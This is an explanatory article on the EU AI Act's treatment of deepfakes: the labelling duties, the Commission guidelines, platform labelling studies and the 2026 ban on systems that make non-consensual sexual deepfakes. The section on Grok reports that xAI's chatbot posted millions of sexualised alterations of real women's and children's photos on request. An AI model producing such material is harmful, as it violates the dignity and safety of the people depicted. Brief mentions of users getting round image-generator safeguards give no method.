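# Does the EU AI Act ban deepfakes?

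## The claim, and how the AI Act is built

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force in August 2024, and its rules have begun to apply in stages. Some of them concern deepfakes, which are images, audio and video that AI has made or altered and that people could mistake for genuine.

The Act does not ban deepfakes in general. Most remain lawful, but anyone who makes them professionally has to disclose that they are artificial. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, and since 2 December 2026 it has banned a narrow class of AI systems. The ban covers systems that produce realistic intimate or sexual material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material.

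### Who makes the claim

The claim is usually worded as "the EU banned deepfakes" or "deepfakes are illegal under the AI Act". No major outlet or official seems to have stated it so flatly. It is not known how common the belief is, because the evidence for it comes from headlines and company blogs, not surveys.

Some news coverage makes the ban sound broader than it is by leaving out a qualifier. eWeek's *EU Lawmakers Vote to Ban Non-Consensual AI Deepfakes in Landslide Decision* (2026) appeared on 27 March, the day after the European Parliament voted on its version of the amendment. The article describes a ban on software that creates non-consensual sexual deepfakes, but someone who reads only the headline would conclude that the ban covers any deepfake made without its subject's consent, including a parody of a prime minister. On 7 May, when negotiators reached a provisional deal, the German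 broadcaster DW published *EU reaches tentative deal on simpler AI rules* (Vaid, 2026). Its opening summary described a ban on using AI to create pornographic deepfakes and did not mention consent.

Other examples predate the amendment and rest on a different part of the Act. *Did the EU just outlaw Skynet?*, a 2025 blog post from the software company Ibexa, goes through the Act's original prohibitions and lists deepfakes "used to defame individuals or sway public opinion" as examples of banned manipulation. Thomé's *Deepfakes Under Scrutiny*, a post on the site of the AI company Aurigin, likewise ties the prohibitions that took effect in February 2025 to "certain uses of deepfakes". Neither post carries much weight as a reading of the law. The Ibexa author says they are not a lawyer and that an AI model wrote part of the text.

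The claim has some basis. The Act forbids AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and a deepfake can be such a technique, but the conditions are strict. Under the amended text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 5*, the technique must materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A defamatory video can ruin a reputation without meeting that test, and a video that merely sways opinion will often fail it too. Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) stresses in *Prohibited practices* that applying Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment. Thomé's "certain uses" is therefore defensible, but Ibexa's examples are too broad.

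### The tiers of the Act

The Act sorts AI by risk. At the top are the prohibited practices of Article 5, which are uses or sales of AI that the Act forbids outright, such as social scoring. The European Commission, the EU's executive, calls them "a very limited set of particularly harmful uses" in *Scope and objectives*. There were originally eight, and the Digital Omnibus on AI added two. *EU AI Act prohibited practices*, a guide on a private website, points out that this tier differs from the others because no documentation, assessment or disclosure can make a listed practice lawful, so the only way to comply is to stop the practice.

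The next tier down covers high-risk systems, including some used in law enforcement, education and biometrics. Companies may sell and use them, but only after meeting a long set of requirements. A system is not high-risk just because it makes deepfakes.

Deepfakes fall under the next level, the transparency duties in Article 50, which allow an activity but require someone to be open about it. Two of these duties matter for deepfakes. Article 50(2) requires AI output to carry a machine-readable mark, a signal that software can detect. Article 50(4) contains the disclosure duty, which requires that people who see or hear a deepfake be told it is artificial. The bottom level covers everything else, which is most AI, and has hardly any obligations.

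Commentators often call the transparency level "limited risk". A post on a University of Sydney internet-policy site uses that label and says that deepfakes require transparency "but not outright bans". That was accurate when the EU first adopted the Act, but it is now out of date for sexual deepfakes.

### Providers and deployers

A person's duties under the Act depend on their role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. In the Commission's example, the developer of a program that screens job applicants is the provider, and a bank that uses the program is a deployer. For a deepfake, the provider might be the company behind a video generator, and the deployer an advertising agency that makes a commercial with it. The provider must add the machine-readable mark,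 and the agency must make the disclosure.

According to the European Commission's guidance, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, providers outside the EU are also bound if people in the EU use their system's output. Under the same guidance, when an agency is the deployer, the animators and designers who work under its instructions are not separate deployers, and the agency is responsible for the label.

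The Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone who uses AI in a personal, non-professional activity, so a private person who makes a deepfake for fun and posts it has no disclosure duty under the Act. This exclusion covers much of what people have in mind when they say that deepfakes are illegal.

### What counts as a deepfake

Article 3(60) defines a "deep fake" as image, audio or video content that AI has generated or manipulated, that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events", and that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". The definition does not cover text, even if it is misleading.

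The European Commission splits this into three criteria, all of which must be met. First, the resemblance must be close. Second, the thing shown must be "existing", which the Commission takes to include any person or event that could plausibly exist or have existed. On that reading, a photograph of a flood that never happened, in a flood-prone town, can be a deepfake even though no real person appears in it. The third criterion, false appearance, depends on context, including what the intended audience expects. A convincing explosion from an action film, which deceives no one in the cinema, might deceive many people if it were presented as war news.

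The definition of a deep fake in Article 3(60) does not mention harm, consent, sex or intent to deceive. It describes how content looks to the people who come across it, so it covers a bank's training video with a synthetic presenter as well as a forged confession. A ban on everything that meets this definition would be very broad. The two prohibitions that the EU added to Article 5 do not mention deep fakes. One refers to realistic material of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity, and the other uses terms from the EU directive on child sexual abuse.

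### Systems, not pictures

Even for this forbidden class, the AI Act does not make a picture illegal. Article 5 forbids three acts: placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service and using it. It does not forbid possessing, viewing or forwarding an image. A pupil who receives a faked nude of a classmate and forwards it to friends has not used an AI system, so the AI Act does not cover the forwarding, though other laws may.

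The same goes for the disclosure duty. An agency that runs a deepfake advertisement without a label breaks the Act and risks a fine, but the Act does not make the advertisement itself illegal or prohibit viewers from sharing it. The Act also does not set up a procedure for getting images taken down.

"The AI Act bans tools behind this abuse," said Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, when the new prohibitions took effect (European Commission, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*). In June, the German regional paper Rhein-Zeitung's *EU-Verbot für sexualisierte Deepfake-KI bekommt grünes Licht* (2026) had also distinguished the tool from the act, reporting that the EU now wanted to forbid both. The act itself is mostly covered by other laws. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) noted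 in August that deepfakes that serve illegal purposes remain subject to criminal, privacy and platform laws.

### Did anyone propose a general ban?

The deepfake rule began as a disclosure requirement in Article 52 of the Commission's April 2021 draft of the Act, which obliged "users" of an AI system (later called "deployers") to disclose that a deepfake was artificial. The draft's list of prohibited practices covered manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring and real-time biometric identification by police, but did not mention deepfakes. Its list of high-risk systems included police tools for detecting deepfakes, but not tools for making them.

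The drafters were acting largely on anticipated harm. In *Die Regulierung von Deepfakes auf EU-Ebene*, a chapter on the EU's proposals, Karaboga writes that a fake video of Barack Obama brought the technology to a wide public in 2018, but that the big scandals people feared had not followed. His title describes the existing rules as a patchwork. *Tackling deepfakes in European policy*, a study from the Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch research institute, described the Commission's draft as an opportunity to reduce some of the risks. But it warned against regulating the technology alone and said a combination of measures would probably be necessary.

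In June 2023, Parliament adopted its own position, which reworded the duty and added consent to the description of a deepfake but still required only a label. The final text, which the EU adopted in 2024, moved the definition to Article 3(60) and the duty to Article 50(4), and separately required providers to mark their output.

Neither the Commission's draft nor Parliament's position contained a general ban, though one of the thousands of amendments tabled by members of Parliament may have proposed one. Scholarship from the time suggests that a ban was being argued for but was not under consideration. Labuz (2023), writing on the draft, urged the EU to use the Act for "stricter countermeasures" and, if necessary, to forbid deepfakes that directly violate the rights of others. That would have been only a partial ban, and Labuz doubted that outright bans would fully work, because most deepfakes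 are meant to deceive and to get around safeguards.

### How the confusion arises

Some of the confusion probably comes from the fines. A deployer that fails to label a deepfake can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, which can easily make the labelling rule sound like a ban. Writers also confuse the maximum fines. *Deepfake, Deep Trouble*, a 2024 post from the Columbia Journal of European Law, gives the fine for breaking the Act's rules as €35 million or 7%. Those figures apply to prohibited practices, so using them in an article about deepfakes makes a missing label look as serious as a prohibited system.

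Headlines in 2026 made the ban sound wider than it is, mostly through small omissions. The news agency AFP reported in May that the EU had agreed to ban "artificial intelligence systems generating sexualised deepfakes", which is close to the law. Khaleej Times ran the report under the headline *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026), which left out "systems". The Slovenian weekly Mladina mentioned both systems and consent in its article of 17 June, but neither in the headline, *Prepoved globokih ponaredkov s spolno vsebino* (2026), "Ban on deepfakes with sexual content". Leaving out "systems" makes the ban seem to cover the pictures themselves, and leaving out "non-consensual" makes it seem to cover a performer who agreed to the use of her likeness.

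*EU AI Act amendments political agreement*, from the consultancy The DPO Centre, went further and described non-consensual intimate images as "commonly referred to as deepfakes". If the word is used that way, the EU has gone a long way towards banning deepfakes, and the disagreement is about what the word means.

Another slip is to suggest that the ban covers private use. In the May 2026 Euronews article *Is EU legislation protecting you from AI deepfakes?*, Heinz wrote that the ban applies to all deployers, "organisations, or individuals". An individual who works professionally can be a deployer, but the Act leaves private use out, and most readers will take "individuals" to mean everybody.

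Accurate wording was available. The law firm Freshfields used the phrase "New rules on deepfakes" in *EU AI Act unpacked #8* (2024). In July 2026, Euronews published *The EU is forcing tech companies to label deepfakes. Will it work?* (2026) on its own site. "Label" is the right verb, although the visible label is the responsibility of whoever deploys the system, whether or not that is a tech company.

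The timing also added to the confusion. On 2 December 2026, the AI Act's ban on nudification systems, which undress people in photographs, began to apply. On the same day, the grace period for machine-readable marks ended for systems that had been on the market before 2 August. Both rules concern synthetic images, but the first forbids certain systems, while the second lets systems continue if they mark their output. Euronews' *EU ban on sexualised AI deepfakes takes effect* (2026), published that afternoon, refers to "deepfake apps" in its browser title but only to "deepfakes" in the title that appears when people share the link. The two dates did not have to coincide, since the version that Parliament backed in March set the marking deadline at 2 November, as eWeek reported.

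## Adverts, satire, films and private posts: deepfakes that may need a label

The disclosure duty in Article 50(4) of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It has an exception for some law-enforcement work and a lighter version for art, satire and fiction. Article 50 does not require anyone to get permission for a deepfake or to keep it from the public. Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*, a law firm's summary, lists "People must know when AI is involved" as its first takeaway.

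The details come mainly from the European Commission's guidelines of 20 July 2026, *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Until the Court rules, national authorities will probably follow the guidelines, since the Commission wrote them partly for that purpose.

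In July the European Commission formally approved only the content of a draft, as the title of its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) indicates. The Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, published the guidelines on 12 November as C/2026/6005. The Commission's web page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), still gives 20 July as the publication date and mentions no change of substance. But the Commission last updated that page on 5 November, a week before the Official Journal version came out, so anyone relying on a particular paragraph should check it in the Official Journal.

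### Who has to disclose, and how

A company that commissions an advert and lets the agency decide whether and how to use AI is not a deployer. A broadcaster or online platform that only carries other people's content is not a deployer either, although the European Commission encourages both to preserve any label. The labelling duty applies to a company outside the EU if it directs its deepfake at the EU or posts it on the open internet. A company that builds its own video generator and makes deepfakes with it is both provider and deployer, so it must add both the machine-readable mark and the label.

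People must be able to see or hear the label without special tools or extra steps. The provider's machine-readable mark is not enough, because someone scrolling past a video won't notice a watermark or metadata that only software can detect. A sentence in the terms of use or a notice several menus deep is not enough either, because people would have to go looking for it.

The label has to reach each viewer by the time they are first exposed to the deepfake. In a video, it naturally goes at the start. If viewers are likely to join partway through, the deployer should repeat it later where possible. A deployer who distributes through other companies should also take proportionate steps, such as contract terms, to make sure the label still appears.

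Deepfakes made before 2 August 2026 do not need a label. Under the European Commission's guidelines, AI-written text on matters of public interest may need one if it was written before that date but published afterwards. The guidelines contain no such rule for deepfakes, so an agency that generated a deepfake advert in July 2026 and released it in September apparently does not have to label it.

### The test for a deepfake

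The European Commission gives three criteria in its online answers. The guidelines list four because they count the kind of subject separately. The first is that the content closely resembles its subject, though the two need not be identical.

The Commission reads the second criterion, "existing", broadly, so even a synthetic woman who matches nobody alive can qualify. It reasons that the duty should reduce deception and fraud, and that an invented but plausible scene can also deceive people. The question was unsettled before July. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, a study of how social media platforms label AI content, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) note that scholars had disagreed about the scope of the definition. Labuz, for example, argued in 2025 against limiting it to directly identifiable people and events. The broad reading suits the purpose of the rule, but it means that "existing"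 excludes little beyond the impossible, and a court might interpret the word more strictly.

Third, the subject must be a person, object, place, entity or event. The European Commission uses "entities" to mean animals and other living things rather than companies.

The fourth criterion is that the content would falsely appear authentic or truthful. Authenticity concerns where the content came from, for example whether a real person actually spoke the words, while truthfulness concerns whether what it shows is correct. The deployer's intentions do not matter, so content can be a deepfake even if it is not meant to defraud anyone. One of the Commission's examples is a video in which a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulates employees on the year's results.

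The test is how the content looks to the audience that the deployer can reasonably foresee. That audience includes children, older people and others who may be easier to mislead, and giving them a false impression can be enough. The deployer does not have to allow for every later copy. For example, a company that shows a video only in its staff newsletter need not assume that the public will see it online.

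Small edits usually do not turn genuine material into a deepfake. The European Commission gives the examples of colour correction, noise reduction and removing a passer-by from the background. Context still matters, because substantial changes to the background of a news photograph may mislead people where the same changes to a product photo would not.

An AI image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not a deepfake under the Act because, although the tower is real, the scene is impossible and misleads nobody. For the same reason, a cheese manufacturer can run an advert with talking mice without a visible label. The company behind the image generator still has to add a machine-readable mark, because Article 50(2) covers synthetic images whether or not they are deepfakes.

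### Adverts

An AI-generated video of a celebrity influencer promoting a product is a deepfake and normally needs the full label, even if the influencer agreed to the video.

An advert can be a deepfake even if it shows no people. The European Commission gives the example of an AI-generated product image, in an advert or on packaging, that makes the product look better than it is. An advert that shows a real car in front of an AI-generated landscape is not a deepfake, as long as it does not mislead people about the car.

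Some adverts may qualify for the lighter disclosure that applies to creative works. The May consultation version, the European Commission's *Draft of the guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026), excluded content with a "primarily" informative or commercial purpose. The July text excludes only content that is "exclusively" informative or commercial, so an advert that is also a short comedy is now more likely to qualify. A synthetic influencer who only demonstrates a sponsored product does not qualify, and neither does a teleshopping-style video with simulated customers.

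### Satire and films

The lighter rules cover deepfakes in works that are "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or similar. The deployer must still disclose the deepfake, but can do so in a way that does not spoil the work. The European Commission counts among these works an altered image that places a politician in a humorous scene to criticise a policy, and a film in which AI has made an actor look younger.

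Using AI to de-age an actor, recreate a dead one or generate a whole performance makes a deepfake, because it changes something essential to how the audience sees the film. Placing real actors in front of an AI-generated ancient city does not, because cinema audiences expect artificial scenery.

The guidelines do not specify the wording or placement of the lighter disclosure. A notice in the opening titles would presumably be enough. One only in the closing credits looks riskier, because the rule about first exposure also applies to these works, although the Commission allows for their special character when applying it.

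"Evidently" means that the audience can tell what kind of work it is. The European Commission looks at the work's style (such as exaggeration), where it appears and what the audience expects. It wants the term read strictly, and the full label applies if the audience could be unsure. In May, its satire example only required the altered image to be clearly meant as criticism, but in July the Commission added that the criticism must be humorous. A grim, realistic fake of a minister taking a bribe, made to protest against corruption, would probably need the full label.

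The July text also has a new rule that deepfakes which are both informative and creative count as informative and need the full label. This makes sense for a documentary that invents footage of a real event, but it is harder to apply to political satire, which often informs its audience about the policy it mocks. A comedy programme that reports real news between its jokes could be classed either way, and the guidelines give no example of one.

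The lighter regime does not cover realistic AI-generated Holocaust scenes on public social media. It also does not cover images of celebrities doing things they never did, if the images have no satirical or fictional purpose. A work that qualifies must still respect other people's rights, and labelling an otherwise unlawful deepfake does not make it lawful.

### Private posts

Private individuals are exempt under Article 3(4), which defines a deployer, and Article 2(10), which removes deployers' obligations from people who use AI in "a purely personal, non-professional activity". Neither provision mentions audience size. The European Commission's examples of exempt use include deepfakes that individuals make in a personal capacity and spread on social media, which covers even a convincing fake of a minister posted on a public account.

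The European Commission's May draft defined the exemption more narrowly. A publicly available deepfake that might affect debate on a matter of public interest did not count as "purely personal". In the draft's example, a resident who made a deepfake of the town's mayor to criticise local policy and shared it on social media would have had to label it. Someone who sent relatives a Christmas card with deepfakes of the family would not. The draft also excluded criminal activity from the exemption. The July text drops both limits.

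The July version is easier to apply because a person's duties no longer depend on the subject of each post. But it also exempts many political deepfakes from labelling, including some with very large audiences. Rijsbosch and colleagues note that the exemption could cover a large share of social media users, which is one reason they think labelling by the platforms will remain essential. A court could still return to something like the May position, since a political video aimed at the general public does not seem "purely personal".

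The exemption does not cover professional activity. Under the July guidelines, anyone who regularly earns money from an activity is acting professionally, and so is a freelancer or someone who uses AI on behalf of a company. The exemption therefore does not cover sponsored posts by an influencer with regular sponsorship income. The company that provides the app must add machine-readable marks even when its customers use it only for personal projects, such as Christmas cards.

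### The Code of Practice, the police and fines

Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code. The Commission announced the final version on 10 June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). The Commission and the AI Board, in which the member states sit, have since confirmed that the Code is adequate (European Commission, *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers*, 2026). For companies that sign, enforcement will focus on whether they keep to the Code, which the Commission presents as a reason to sign (European Commission, *Benefits of becoming a signatory of the Code of Practice*, 2026).

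A company that does not sign the Code has to show by other means that it complies. The European Commission expects the company to compare its own measures with those in the Code and warns that the company may receive more requests for information. Authorities may take a signatory's commitments into account when they set a fine.

The Code includes common EU icons. The March draft had one icon for content made entirely by AI and another for existing human-made content that AI had partly altered, according to *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026).

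Police and other authorities can use a deepfake without disclosure if the law authorises this for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime. The European Commission requires the law to authorise the undisclosed use explicitly, so a general power to investigate is apparently not enough.

A large company that leaves out a required label can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the lower amount is the limit, so a small agency with a turnover of €10 million risks at most €300,000. EU institutions face fines of up to €750,000. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them.

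### How much the platforms label

Rijsbosch and colleagues studied Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August and September 2026, just after the labelling duty began to apply. They measured what the platforms do under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services. The DSA lists prominent markings on deepfakes among the measures very large platforms can take against systemic risks, but does not strictly require them. The results are therefore weak evidence of how many deployers broke the AI Act. The posts also dated back as far as August 2023, and private individuals, who have no duty to label, may have made many of them.

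The researchers collected 10,722 posts by searching for 20 keywords, 15 about risky subjects, such as "war" and "flood", and five about AI itself. They examined a random subsample of 500 posts by hand, using the Commission's four criteria. Among the 400 posts from the risk keywords, they found 43 deepfakes, of which 14 (33%) had a platform label. The deepfakes in the subsample had a median of 160,000 views. The number of deepfakes is small, and the researchers may have missed the best fakes because they counted a post as artificial only if it showed clear signs.

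They also tested the platforms directly. On 21 September they uploaded 17 images and videos from ten AI tools, all showing a realistic person walking down a street. YouTube received only the videos. The platforms automatically labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%) within 24 hours:

| Platform | Uploads | Labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 17 | 14 (82%) |
| TikTok | 17 | 10 (59%) |
| X | 17 | 7 (41%) |
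| YouTube | 8 | 5 (63%) |

Fifteen of the 17 files contained signals that freely available tools could detect, so the platforms could have applied many more labels. The results were still an improvement on an earlier 2026 test by the publication Indicator, which used fewer AI tools and found that Instagram labelled only 14% of uploads.

When the researchers downloaded their posts again, most of the original signals were gone, although those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools look for tended to survive. If someone saves such a video and posts it elsewhere, the next platform may therefore be unable to recognise it as AI-generated. The test took place before 2 December, when the grace period for older AI systems to add marks ended, and the results may have improved since.

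### Whether labels help

Research on how people respond to labels is mixed. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite several studies in which labels helped people to recognise AI content and countered misinformation. Others found that labels did not cancel the harm and made people doubt true claims illustrated with AI. Some also found that people became more likely to believe misleading AI content that had no label, which is worrying if two-thirds of the deepfakes on risky subjects are unlabelled. Labelled posts can also attract less engagement, which gives creators a commercial reason to leave the label off.

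Sekwenz doubts that the categories are clear enough to apply fairly. Beauty filters, AI-generated captions and extended backgrounds are neither simply real nor simply fake, and a wrong label can damage genuine content. Sekwenz cites research on TikTok's COVID-19 labels, which found that 37.3% of the videos examined were benign but had a warning label. Politicians can also exploit the uncertainty by dismissing authentic recordings as AI.

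Sekwenz was writing about the March draft of the Code, and the July guidelines have since answered some of these questions. For example, they treat colour correction and background extension in adverts as likely to be minor. But the test is still hard to apply. In the platform study, pairs of experienced coders used a detailed codebook based on the guidelines. Before they discussed their differences, their agreement on the main questions was only 0.59 to 0.69 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. An advertising agency without such a codebook will probably find borderline cases at least as difficult.

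Platforms also report removing synthetic media far more often than labelling it. In the EU's database of moderation decisions, Sekwenz found about 153 million statements about synthetic media up to April 2026. About 130 million recorded removals and 1.4 million recorded labels. These figures depend on what platforms choose to report, and they do not show that platforms removed content because it was synthetic.

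The Commission supports labels because, it argues, people make better decisions when they know that content is artificial. Rijsbosch and colleagues add that platforms already label much AI content and could fix many of the gaps with existing methods. They recommend that platforms check consistently for standard signals, keep those signals in the file after upload and show every label on the content itself. Instagram and YouTube sometimes put the label only in the description. The recommended steps would be much less effective against people who deliberately remove the signals before posting a deepfake, because reliable automatic detection is then very difficult.

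## Sexual deepfakes: the systems that the AI Act now forbids

The EU has gone beyond requiring disclosure for sexual deepfakes and banned some of the systems that make them, because a label does little for the person depicted. A fake nude made from her photograph can humiliate her even if every viewer knows it is fake. When the new prohibitions took effect on 2 December 2026, Henna Virkkunen said in the European Commission's press release that neither transparency nor removing the images afterwards was nearly enough.

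### Grok and the passage of the amendment

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025 to simplify the AI Act and postpone some of its duties. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who helped steer the bill through, says he made sure it also dealt with nudification (Irish Legal News, *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*). Member states came to call the proposal the "Grok amendment", according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

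Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on the social network X. From late December 2025, users asked it to alter photographs of real women and children, and it posted the results publicly. Typical requests were "put her in a bikini" and "remove her clothes", according to a news report carried by LexisNexis.

One of the two main estimates of the scale comes from *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), an article for The New York Times. It found that Grok had posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. The newspaper ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. It estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images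 of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. It classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and estimated a total of about 3 million sexualised images. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, from which the Center estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because the sample contained so few of these images, sampling error alone means the total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

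Neither estimate shows how many of the images would fall under the new ban, because neither method tested for consent and the Center counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear. A fake bikini picture is outside the ban unless it shows intimate parts or sexual activity, so the "Grok amendment" does not cover one of the most typical requests people made to Grok.

Parliament adopted its position on 26 March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, and negotiators reached a provisional deal on 7 May. The final vote in June was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release. Neither vote measures support for the ban alone, because the same bill postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The Official Journal published the amendment on 24 July, and companies had until 2 December to make their systems comply.

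### What the prohibitions cover

The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), added two points to Article 5(1) of the AI Act. Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activities. It applies only if the person has not given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" to that generation or manipulation. Agreeing to pose for a nude photograph therefore does not count as consent to an AI-generated sex video.

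The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, clarify the terms. Intimate parts include the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. "Realistic" refers to a credible depiction of the person's face, voice or body. A depiction can be realistic even if the setting is absurd or the body does not match the person's real one.

Point (bb) covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, as defined in Directive 2011/93/EU. It contains no exception for consent and does not require an identifiable child, so it can cover wholly synthetic material. It does not apply where national law provides a "without right" defence. The European Union's examples are authorities investigating crime and red-teaming, in which testers check whether a system complies by trying to make it produce forbidden output.

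Both points sound absolute, but Article 5(1a) narrows them. A provider may not put a system on the market or into service if making the forbidden material is its intended purpose. A provider of any other system breaks the ban only if all of the following are true:

- The system's design, training, capabilities or features make the forbidden output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible.
- Users can get that output without significant technical modification.
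- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent the output and to correct misuse that someone has observed or reported.

A single unusual result is therefore not enough for the ban to apply. The European Union also says that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images.

A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system in order to make the forbidden material. An advertising agency can use an image generator with weak safeguards to make shoe adverts, even though the generator's provider may be breaking the law. The agency does not break the ban if the generator unexpectedly produces a nude image of the person modelling the shoes.

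### Applying the ban to particular cases

The answer in some cases follows fairly directly from the text and the recitals. In the table, the person depicted is an adult who has not consented, unless otherwise noted.

| Case | Banned? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A shop's app shows a customer in different clothes | No | No intimate parts are visible |
| A cartoon of a naked politician | No | The body is not realistic |
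| Someone brightens an existing nude photograph | No | The edit does not increase exposure |
| Someone removes the underwear from a photograph | Yes | The edit exposes intimate parts |
| A realistic nude of an invented person | No | Nobody is identifiable |
| A performer explicitly agrees to a particular AI sex scene | No | She has consented to that material |

The cartoon exception applies only to point (ba), as does the exception for edits in Article 5(1b). For material that depicts children, whether cartoons are covered depends on the directive's definition.

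The ban most clearly targets purpose-built nudification apps, but even such an app could be lawful if it worked only with the depicted person's consent. The European Union expects a system intended for intimate material to have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate that consent. A checkbox where the uploader confirms that the person agreed hardly meets that standard, since anyone can tick it.

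A general image generator that undresses real people on request and has no safeguards also breaks the ban, even if the provider advertises it for holiday pictures. If the generator has good safeguards and a user gets around them with an unusual prompt, the provider is probably not in breach, but it must respond once it sees the workaround or receives reports of it. A provider that leaves a well-known workaround in place will find it hard to argue that its safeguards are adequate.

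Face swaps are harder to fit into the text, but Article 5(1b) probably does not exempt them. Someone who puts a colleague's face on an actor in an existing pornographic video does not expose more of the actor's body or change the sexual act, so the edit might seem exempt. But the colleague was not in the original video, and the swap creates new sexual material of her. The exempt edits that the recitals list, such as changing the background or the contrast, do not change who is depicted.

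### How good the safeguards must be

One objection to the ban is that the Act does not define "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, so a provider could face a very large fine for misjudging which safeguards are enough.

Under Recital 12, safeguards must be reasonable for the specific system. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the likelihood that the system will produce it. The European Union lists measures that could count, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, detecting abuse and acting on reports. Recital 14 presents the ban as proportionate partly because systems with other purposes need only reasonable and adequate measures.

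It is still unclear how effective the safeguards must be. Article 5(1a) requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while the recital also accepts a sufficient reduction in its likelihood. Recitals help courts to interpret a law but cannot override its articles. The state of the art also changes, so a filter that was adequate in December 2026 may not be a year later. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the new prohibitions, and the consultation runs until 8 January 2027.

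Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are particularly difficult to correct because the developer cannot take back the copies. The European Union says that corrective measures should take account of how a provider released its system, including as open source. It is unclear how much fine-tuning counts as "significant technical modification". A website operator that builds a nudification service on somebody else's open model is the provider of that service. Whether the model's developer has also broken the ban depends on exactly what it released and with what protections.

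*Targeted and Ignored*, an October policy brief by Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), calls for the rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models and "gateway" sites, which link to nudification apps from pages about named people. The researchers searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, including 46 women, or about one in six of the Parliament's female members. But "associated with" is broad. The researchers found manipulated images online for eight members, all women, while 22 members appeared on gateway sites. Some other results were only search records of content that might never have existed.

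A gateway page that only links to an app is not an AI system, so its operator does not seem to break Article 5 by running it. The brief therefore identifies a gap in the ban, although its figures do not measure how often people use the links to make images.

### Does a private user break the ban?

A teenager who uses an app to undress a classmate in a photograph probably does not break the AI Act, although the app's provider does. Article 5(1)(ba) forbids "the use" of a nudification system without specifying whose use, but Article 5(1a) limits this to use by a deployer, and private users are not deployers. The teenager may well be committing a crime under national law.

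Official statements vary in how clearly they explain this. The European Parliament wrote that the prohibition also applies to "deployers" who use the systems for this purpose, which is accurate but unclear to readers who do not know the definition of that term. The European Commission wrote that such systems cannot be "used in the EU", without mentioning the exception for private use. McNamara told Irish Legal News that "those deliberately using AI to create these images must be prohibited" from doing so, but the Act's ban on use covers only professional users.

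One argument for the broader reading is that the personal-use exemption does not cover criminal activity, a limit included in the Commission's May draft on labelling. Someone who commits a crime by making a fake nude could then be a deployer. The July text dropped that limit, but a court could still accept the argument for Article 5, particularly because the amendment's stated aim is to protect victims. The final guidelines on the new prohibitions may also address the question.

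Even on the narrower reading, the exemption for personal use does not cover someone who regularly sells fake nudes, because that is professional activity. It also does not cover a hobbyist who builds an undressing app and offers it to the public, even for free, because the hobbyist is then a provider and the exemption applies only to deployers.

### The older ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a), the Act's original ban on manipulative and deceptive techniques, can also apply to deepfakes that meet its strict conditions on distorted decisions and significant harm.

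The Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices give the example of a chatbot that uses a synthetic voice to impersonate a friend or relative and scam someone. This fits the conditions well, since the victim believes that her son is on the phone and transfers savings she would not otherwise have sent.

Other deepfakes fit less well. A fake video of a candidate may deceive voters, but it would be difficult to prove that it changed their decisions and caused significant harm. The wording also refers to a system that "deploys" the deceptive technique. A chatbot that talks to the victim clearly does this, but with an ordinary video generator, the deception may come entirely from the person who posts the clip. It is doubtful whether the generator's provider would then be responsible.

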